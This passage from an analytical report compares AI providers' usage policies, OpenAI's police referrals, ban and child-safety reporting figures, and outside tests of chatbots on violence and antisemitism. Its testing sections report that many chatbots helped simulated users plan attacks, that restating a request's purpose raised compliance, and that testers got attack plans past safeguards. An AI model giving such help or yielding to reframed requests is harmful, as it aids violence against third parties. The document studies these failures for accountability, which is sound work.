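If the complaints are accurate, much of the worst material was fiction, and neither OpenAI's policy nor the law forbids violent fiction. Someone writing a thriller about a school shooting might ask for many of the same scenes, and so might a bullied teenager who writes revenge fantasies but would never hurt anyone.

Some details should worry a reviewer more. In the alleged stories, the user was the killer, under her own name or addressed as "you", and she asked for them repeatedly. The alleged remark about the shopping mall is more worrying still, because it was apparently about her own plans rather than part of a story. But many innocent people write about themselves, and writers may return to the same scene many times. None of these signs means much alone, which is why OpenAI has begun looking for patterns across a user's conversations when a single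 message may seem harmless.

It is also unclear how the stories were related to the attack. Writing them may have been a rehearsal that made the attack easier for her to imagine, or a symptom of an intention she already had. For some other users, writing such stories may be a harmless outlet. A reviewer who treats every violent story as a rehearsal will report many people who are writing fiction and have no plans for violence.

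### The case for a lower threshold, and its cost

OpenAI reported a 25-year-old Florida man to the FBI after he threatened in ChatGPT conversations to kill his former girlfriend, according to IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese account of USA Today's reporting. He had begun confiding in ChatGPT in March 2026 after a break-up, and was making the threats by the end of the month. In May, federal agents gave the local sheriff two months of his messages. A deputy who read them thought they went beyond venting and showed repeated rehearsal and planning.

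The police then checked on the woman, who had kept screenshots of his harassing and threatening messages. They arrested him, and in August he pleaded guilty to three felonies, including aggravated stalking, in return for eight years' probation and no prison. APPSO's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), another Chinese article, adds that he must wear an ankle monitor for the first two years and may not own a gun.

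The case is encouraging but easy. He had an identifiable target and a deadline, so he would have met the older threshold too, and *Tarasoff* would fit him far better than it fits Van Rootselaar. The woman's screenshots also gave the police evidence from outside the chats. A lower threshold is meant for cases with no identifiable target, deadline or outside evidence.

Suppose that 100 of a chatbot's 100 million users are planning to kill someone. Under a strict threshold, the company refers 30 of them, along with one in a million of everybody else:

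| | Planners referred | Others referred | Share of referrals that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict threshold | 30 | 100 | 23% |
| Looser threshold | 60 | 1,000 | 6% |

With these invented numbers, using the looser threshold catches 30 more people planning attacks, but it also means reporting to the police about 900 more people who weren't planning anything, or 30 for each extra planner. If every report led only to a polite phone call, most people would accept that trade, since each planner might kill several people. That trade is harder to accept if some of those 900 are in a psychotic episode when armed officers come to the door. The real ratio could be much better or much worse.

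A lower threshold could also make people hide what they are thinking. APPSO raises the possibility that users who fear monitoring will censor themselves, so that those who most need help stop showing it. Users were already angry in 2025, when Futurism reported that OpenAI might pass their chats to the police. If enough of them move to models that run on their own computers, where nobody monitors their chats, a lower threshold could catch fewer people who are planning violence.

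Companies can take milder steps than calling the police. In April OpenAI announced a feature that lets adults name a trusted contact, whom the company can notify when the user may need support. That might work well for a frightened or suicidal user, but it is a poor way to deal with someone who intends to shoot her own family.

### How many referrals there are

Bot Mutiny reports that OpenAI, by its own count, made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, points out that the company gave no baseline, so nobody can tell how much the looser criteria raised the number.

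OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* gives exact figures for the first half of 2026, including 126,597 reports to NCMEC, but not the number of referrals to police over violence. The 28 emergency requests it lists came from governments asking OpenAI for users' data.

Two hundred referrals is few for a service of ChatGPT's size, which suggests that the threshold is still high. The count doesn't show whether OpenAI is referring the right people, because the company hasn't published how many referrals led to an arrest, a hospital admission or a visit that found no threat. OpenAI has promised safety reports for 2027, but a count of referrals in them wouldn't reveal an error rate unless the police also told the company what they found.

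### What other companies do

Anthropic's usage policy promises reports to the authorities only in cases of child sexual abuse, but the company also reports threats to the police. The San Francisco Focal's *Anthropic Reported Users to SFPD for Threats Made in Claude Chats* (2026), based on police records, counts at least nine reports in 2026 about threats to Anthropic's staff and offices. Five concerned threats made in conversations with Claude. In those cases the company gave police information identifying the users, even when its own security staff doubted the threats were credible.

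These cases are some of the only public evidence of how sure a company is when it makes a referral, and Anthropic does not seem to have been very sure. But the threats were against Anthropic, and an employer has good reason to be extra careful about threats to its own employees. The reports don't show whether it would call the police as quickly about a threat to somebody's former wife. Brinsa (2026), a consultant who counted two referrals within six weeks, complains in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can* that Anthropic has published no threshold for either.

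DeepSeek's promise to report suspected illegal activity doesn't specify how serious or certain a threat must be, and xAI's covers only suspected CSAM. OpenAI's wording is vague in places, but users and courts can at least hold the company to it.

### What governments have asked for

Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's safety team two weeks after the shooting. They told the company to strengthen its safety protocols quickly or face legislation, according to Reuters' *Canada tells OpenAI to boost safety measures* (2026). O'Leary replied with the letter, promising not only the looser criteria but also direct contacts with Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return, and regular checks on the thresholds that OpenAI's automated systems use to flag violence. These commitments are voluntary, and a later management could drop them.

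Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, thinks this is the real problem. He told Bond in September that companies should have to report violent threats, and that nobody had yet built "a meaningful regulatory regime". He argued that the only people currently examining the safety systems are those who profit from the product.

In the United States, the pressure has come mostly through the courts. In June 2026, Florida became the first state to sue OpenAI and Altman, accusing the company of marketing ChatGPT as safe without warning users of its dangers. The state's attorney general is also criminally investigating OpenAI over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The alleged gunman is said to have asked ChatGPT for advice.

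The most relevant federal law is the Stored Communications Act, which restricts what communications providers may reveal about their customers. APPSO explains that the Act lets a company disclose users' data in an emergency but doesn't require it to. When OpenAI cited the Act as a reason to keep Van Rootselaar's chats sealed, Corley found that the company hadn't shown that the Act covers ChatGPT. If it doesn't, the Act doesn't protect even harmless users from being reported.

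## Where the providers agree and differ

All six providers forbid sexual content involving children. They agree much less about who counts as a child, and less still about violence and harassment. The table compares the policies in force in early December 2026 at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI (whose policy uses the name SpaceXSI) and DeepSeek. Meta's column relies partly on internal rules that leaked in 2025 and may have changed since.

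| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age of a minor | Under 18 everywhere | Under 18 | Not given | Mostly under 18 | Not given | Under 18 "or the minimum age required in your country" |
| Sexual fiction and roleplay about minors | Bans both by name | Bans sexualising children; names only teenagers' roleplay | Bans anything that "relates to" abuse | Bans romantic roleplay involving a minor | Bans sexualising children; names neither | Bans personas of minors |
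| Sexual content about adults | Bans it | No general ban | Bans it | Treats it as unacceptable | Bans it only for real people's likenesses | Bans it |
| Verbs used for violence | Incite, facilitate, promote; glorify, if graphic | None | Facilitate, incite | None in the leaked image rules, which bar death and gore | Promote, for critical harm only | Facilitate, promote, incite, glorify |
| Harassment of individuals | Bans humiliating, bullying and harassing | Bans threats, intimidation and harassment | Bans harassment, bullying and insults | Treats "harmful" material as unacceptable | Names stalking, doxxing and defamation | Bans content that may even upset someone |
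| Stated exceptions | Some government contracts | Approved partners, case by case | Education, documentary, science, art, public benefit | Some demeaning statements about groups | Testing, with written consent | None |
| Reporting | CSAM, activity that helps produce or spread it, children at imminent risk | Apparent CSAM and other child sexual abuse | Not mentioned | Files CyberTipline reports | Suspected CSAM | Any suspected crime |

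The agreement among providers roughly follows criminal law, which bans child sexual abuse images in most countries but leaves most insults and praise of violence to the companies' own rules.

Anthropic's rules address fiction most explicitly, and DeepSeek has the broadest bans on violence and harassment, but no company has the strictest rule in every row.

Stating the age at which someone counts as an adult matters most when a company allows explicit content about adults. OpenAI allows some of this content and sets the age at 18. xAI also allows it but gives no age, so a user who wanted sexual content about a seventeen-year-old character could argue that seventeen is above the age of consent in many places. Google gives no age either, but this matters less because it also bans explicit content about adults.

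None of the companies uses the verb "justify" in its rules. Three use "promote", although xAI applies it only to critical harm. The newspaper column defending the punch probably breaks DeepSeek's rules and possibly Anthropic's, while OpenAI, Google and xAI appear to allow it.

The widest bans catch the most harmless writing, so they most need exceptions. Google and DeepSeek both have bans among the widest, but Google also has some of the widest exceptions, while DeepSeek lists none. Anthropic's exception for government customers does not cover novelists.

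The last row does not reliably show what companies report. Google must follow the US reporting law whatever it promises in its policy, and OpenAI promises in a separate statement to notify the police about imminent violence.

### Counting what the policies prohibit

Two academic studies have compared policies more systematically. *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (Klyman, 2024) collected the policies of 30 developers as they stood in April 2024. The developers included every company in the table except xAI, along with image, video and audio companies such as Midjourney and Runway.

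Klyman read each policy line by line and listed every distinct use that any of them prohibited, 127 in all. He then checked each policy against the whole list. A policy counted as containing a prohibition only if it used nearly identical language.

Of the 30 policies, 26 explicitly banned harassment or abuse, but only 21 explicitly banned harm to children or CSAM. The lower figure more likely reflects the counting method than a tolerance of child abuse. A policy that banned "illegal content" would prohibit CSAM but wouldn't count as an explicit ban. Harassment is often legal, so a company that wants to ban it has to name it.

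Klyman counted 69 prohibitions at Anthropic, 46 at OpenAI and 14 at Writer, a start-up that sells writing tools to businesses. These totals measure how detailed a policy is, not how strict it is. For example, DeepSeek's single rule against upsetting people prohibits far more ordinary writing than several of Anthropic's narrower clauses combined.

Klyman adds that these bans generally cover requests to generate harmful content. Models will still classify such content, so a moderator can paste in a message and ask whether it is abusive.

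Davidson and colleagues looked at fewer companies but more recent texts. They collected the terms of Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, OpenAI and xAI in November 2025. Because Anthropic's terms were the most comprehensive, the researchers listed their clauses, checked the other four companies' terms against the list, and added any that Anthropic lacked. They then marked which companies had at least one rule in each of 15 categories.

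All five companies banned endangering children and inciting violence or hateful behaviour. All except xAI banned bullying, humiliating or shaming people. Anthropic, DeepSeek and Google had specific rules against sexually explicit content, while OpenAI and xAI did not.

Every company in the study except Google has since revised its terms, but none of the revisions changes the entries for child safety, incitement or explicit content. Only xAI's blank entry for harmful content now looks out of date. Davidson and colleagues include both animal cruelty and bullying in that category, and SpaceXSI banned animal cruelty in August 2026. By their definition, xAI would arguably now get a "yes", even though its policy still has no rule against bullying.

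Davidson and colleagues left Google blank on privacy, which is puzzling even for November 2025 because the company's policy, unchanged since 2024, forbids violating people's privacy and tracking them without consent. A stalker who used Gemini to follow a former partner would break both rules. The researchers may have counted these clauses under other headings, since they mention the one on tracking in their discussion of surveillance. Entries in a yes-or-no table like this therefore depend on how researchers classify each clause as well as on what the companies wrote.

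### Testing chatbots on planned attacks

A customer can't learn from a policy how often a model follows it. Several groups have tested many chatbots with the same requests, most of them about planning violence.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), which also counted Grok's sexualised images, ran one such test with the broadcaster CNN in November and December 2025. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, the researchers created accounts as 13-year-old boys and worked through 18 scenarios, including school shootings, political assassinations and attacks on synagogues. They tested ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Microsoft's Copilot, Meta AI, DeepSeek, Perplexity, Snapchat's My AI, Character.AI and Replika, but not Grok.

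The prompts contained hints about the user's motives, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. Most people who ask about a public building mean no harm, but the hints gave each chatbot a reason to be suspicious.

Across all ten chatbots, about 75% of responses gave the user some help. Perplexity helped in 100% of its responses and Meta AI in 97%. Only Claude and My AI refused more than half the time. If each chatbot gave the same number of responses, the other six, including ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, helped in nearly 80% of theirs on average.

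The researchers also recorded whether a chatbot discouraged the user. According to Briefly's *8 in 10 AI Chatbots Likely to Help Plan Attacks, Hate Crimes*, they counted a response as discouragement if the chatbot recognised the violent intent and warned about safety, morality or the law. Claude did this in 76% of its responses and was the only chatbot to do it consistently. It declined to help in 68%, so in at least 8% of its responses it warned the user without refusing. Some of those responses may also have included an answer.

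CCDH argued that Claude's results prove that effective safeguards exist and asked why other companies don't use them. *Ai chatbots investigation help teens plan violence* includes the companies' replies. Meta told CNN it had put in an unspecified fix. Microsoft said new safety features had improved Copilot's responses, while Google and OpenAI said they had since introduced new models. Character.AI pointed to its prominent disclaimers and the fictional nature of its conversations.

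Google and OpenAI's objection is reasonable, because a test from late 2025 can't show how the models of late 2026 behave. Gizmodo also described the findings as limited in scope and statistical rigour. Eighteen scenarios are enough to distinguish Claude from Meta AI, but too few to rank two chatbots that scored a few points apart. The test also measured help with planning an attack, which most of these policies treat as a different offence from praising one.

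A larger test followed in July 2026, described in Tech Against Terrorism's *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026). The London non-profit gave 27 models a benchmark of almost 2,500 single questions based on how real terrorists have tried to use AI. The models fully refused in 57% of responses. In another 15% they opened with a refusal but then supplied the content, so a count based only on first sentences would have wrongly included those replies as refusals.

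About a third of responses gave an attacker useful help beyond what is easy to find with a web search. Only 15% of responses began with a refusal and then complied, so more than half of the useful responses must have helped without first refusing.

Claude and Falcon3, a model from the United Arab Emirates, ranked safest, with the Chinese company MiniMax close behind. Two models from Mistral did badly. Two open models with their safety controls removed did worst, complying with 89% and 100% of requests. Among the other models, safety didn't depend on whether the company had released the weights, which suggests that a downloadable model can refuse well until someone alters it.

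Tech Against Terrorism also repeated some requests with the same technical content but a different stated purpose, and compliance rose from 17% to 42%. This is a serious weakness for policies that depend on why a user wants something, such as Google's exception for education, because a model usually can't verify the user's stated purpose.

The models refused about 80% of questions about explosives but only about a third of those about some other weapons. They may have learned to avoid particular subjects without learning to recognise an attacker.

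Tech Against Terrorism calls its results a conservative floor because the benchmark used only single questions in English and covered 26 of the 151 uses on the organisation's list. It also offers to help developers build safeguards, so it has some interest in showing that they need them.

In October it extended the work to more than 130 models, and three in five failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations*. A model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100, or if it gave even one complete and specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. That second condition is very strict. Suppose a test includes 200 such questions and a model answers one in 200 on average. It would still fail about 63% of the time, because it needs only one bad answer:

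chance of failing = 1 − 0.995^200 ≈ 0.63

A strict standard is reasonable for this subject, since an attacker may need only one good answer. But the headline figure doesn't distinguish a model that helped once from one that helped every time.

A high ranking also doesn't mean a model can withstand a determined tester. In November 2026, investigators at the Government Accountability Office, Congress's watchdog, got attack proposals from all four chatbots they tested (Claude, Grok, ChatGPT and Gemini), according to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026).

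### Hateful arguments, and the missing test on justifying violence

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, has tested models from all six companies in the table. ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026) describes more than 25,000 chats between August and October 2025, which human and AI evaluators scored.

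The chats covered 37 topics in three areas: prejudice against Jews, hostility to Zionism, and extremist ideas from across the political spectrum. The researchers used survey questions, open-ended prompts, longer conversations, document summaries and images. They tried to behave like ordinary users rather than people determined to get harmful content.

The Algemeiner's *ADL Ranks Grok as the Worst AI Chatbot at Detecting Antisemitism* reports that Claude scored 80 out of 100, ChatGPT 57, DeepSeek 50, Gemini 49, Meta's Llama 31 and Grok 21. The models were better at rebutting familiar myths, such as Jewish control of the media, than at handling extremist material.

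These scores only loosely match the companies' written rules. Grok came last, and xAI's policy doesn't mention hate speech. Llama came next to last, and Meta's leaked standards allowed its chatbots to demean people based on a protected attribute, though those standards covered Meta's own chatbots and not downloaded copies of Llama. Google explicitly bans content that facilitates hate speech, yet Gemini scored below DeepSeek and ChatGPT. Six models are too few to separate the effect of policy from the effect of training.

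ADL's definitions affect the scores too. People disagree about when hostility to Zionism is antisemitic, and someone who uses a different definition from ADL's will reject some of its scores. ADL also scored whether a model argued back, which most usage policies don't require, so a model could refuse to write anything hateful and still lose points for a neutral answer.

The document summaries were the closest task in these tests to a request for justification. On average, the models did worst on them. They sometimes gave arguments for a hateful theory, such as the claim that Jews control the financial system, without calling the theory harmful or giving any counterarguments.

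That is bad for a teenager who doesn't know the theory is false, but a moderator who asks for a summary of an extremist pamphlet may want only what the pamphlet argues. OpenAI's February 2025 rules let its model summarise most material that a user supplies, so some of what ADL marked as failure could be behaviour that OpenAI intended.

None of these tests involved asking a chatbot to justify violence. CCDH and Tech Against Terrorism tested whether chatbots would help with attacks, and ADL tested how they handled prejudice and extremist ideas. Digital Public Square's *Can AI Chatbots Safely Navigate Conversations Involving Radicalization to Violence?* announces a benchmark that may come closer. The organisation is developing it with the Christchurch Call Foundation, which grew out of the response to the 2019 mosque shootings in New Zealand.

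The benchmark will use conversations, which should suit this subject better than single questions. A chatbot might refuse to defend a murder but come to agree, over twenty messages, that a user's enemies deserve whatever happens to them.

A test of how chatbots apply these rules will be hard to score because the companies disagree on the right answers. Refusing to write a school essay defending Brutus would be a mistake under Google's guidelines for Gemini, which have no rule against defending a past attack, but it might be correct under DeepSeek's wording. If testers used one answer key for every model, the scores would partly reflect which company's policy the testers preferred. Testers could avoid this by scoring each model against its own company's rules, but then a company could raise its score by weakening its rules.

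### Bans and appeals

Enforcement figures might seem a better basis for comparison, since they record what companies actually did. Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans and how many users appeal. The totals come from Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026) and its earlier editions for the first half and second half of 2025:

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Share of appeals that succeeded |
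|---|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | About 3% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | About 3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | About 11% |

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic banned almost eight times as many accounts as in the previous six months and reversed about 25 times as many bans. The larger increase in reversals could mean that Anthropic's systems became less accurate, that the company became more willing to admit mistakes, or that it gave innocent users a better way to explain themselves.

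The 11% isn't the share of bans that were wrong, because only about 3% of banned users appealed, and people with a good case are more likely to appeal than someone running a thousand fake accounts for spam. The reversed bans come to about 0.4% of all bans, which is closer to a minimum for the error rate, since some innocent users never appeal. Even at that minimum, 42,000 people or businesses lost access to Claude by mistake.

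These figures also cover every kind of violation, including breaking Anthropic's commercial terms and using Claude from countries where it isn't available. Nobody outside the company can tell how many of the 11.4 million bans concerned violence, harassment or children. All of the bans came before November 2026, when Anthropic began to allow penalties on suspicion, so the next figures may rise for that reason alone.

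OpenAI's transparency page gives no totals for bans or appeals. Klyman found in 2024 that developers rarely explained how they enforced their policies. Klyman also pointed out that China's rules required developers to enforce those policies, while the EU's AI Act and American companies' voluntary commitments did not require any enforcement at all.

### Reports to NCMEC

More companies publish figures for reports of child sexual exploitation, because US law requires the reports. Those from OpenAI and Anthropic are specific to AI services:

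| Company | Period | Reports | Pieces of content |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | January–June 2024 | 947 | 3,252 |
| OpenAI | January–June 2025 | 75,027 | 74,559 |
| OpenAI | January–June 2026 | 126,597 | 126,226 |
| Anthropic | January–June 2025 | Not given | 613 |
| Anthropic | July–December 2025 | Not given | 5,005 |
| Anthropic | January–June 2026 | 15,079 | Not given |

OpenAI's child exploitation reports rose 79-fold between 2024 and 2025, but the pieces of content in them rose only 23-fold. The average report covered more than three pieces in 2024 and has covered about one since then. A change in how OpenAI groups content into reports therefore seems to explain a good part of the apparent surge. The figures for both years come from Briefly's *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year*.

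The recent ratio is slightly at odds with OpenAI's own advice to combine everything about one user in a single report. But it is an average, and some reports may contain no files while others contain dozens. OpenAI's *Report on Child Safety Reporting* says that the company may send several reports about the same user or the same content, and that the total includes supplementary reports, so the number of reports is not the number of offenders or images.

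Anthropic's figures have a similar problem. The company counted pieces of content in 2025 and reports in 2026, so readers can't calculate how much its reporting grew.

For 2026 Anthropic does say how it found the material, which OpenAI's page doesn't. Hash matching produced 12,614 reports, or about 84% of the total. Its classifier for new abuse images produced 2,018, and another 193 concerned grooming, enticement, trafficking or a child at imminent risk. (These add up to 254 fewer than the total, and Anthropic doesn't explain the difference.)

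The figure of 193 is strikingly low for a company whose main product is text. Perhaps few people use Claude for grooming, but Anthropic could equally be missing most such conversations, because a manipulative conversation is much harder to detect than a known image.

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI filed about eight times as many reports as Anthropic. The companies have different numbers of users, and ChatGPT makes realistic pictures while Claude doesn't, so this ratio doesn't measure how dangerous their products are for children or how conscientious the companies are. They may also count different things. OpenAI's total includes requests for CSAM as well as uploads, while Anthropic describes its hash matching and classifiers as tools for detecting uploads.

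Ranking companies by their number of reports can make the one that protects children better look worse. Suppose users upload 1,000 abuse images to each of two chatbots, and one company finds 900 while the other finds 100. If each files one report per image, the company that found more will appear to have nine times the problem. *OpenAI's child exploitation reports increased sharply this year* points out that a single company's reports can also rise over time because its automated moderation or reporting criteria changed, without any increase in abuse.

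Other companies' figures are even harder to compare with these. Google publishes the number of reports it sends to NCMEC but not the share that involves AI, so its total combines reports from Gemini with those from services such as email and file storage. xAI and DeepSeek promise in their terms to make reports, but those terms contain no figures.

Amazon has reported suspected abuse material that it found in data collected for training its AI models. These reports are not evidence that customers asked a chatbot for such material. Including them in a ranking of AI services would make Amazon look worse than a company that trained on the same data without checking it, because that company would have had nothing to report.
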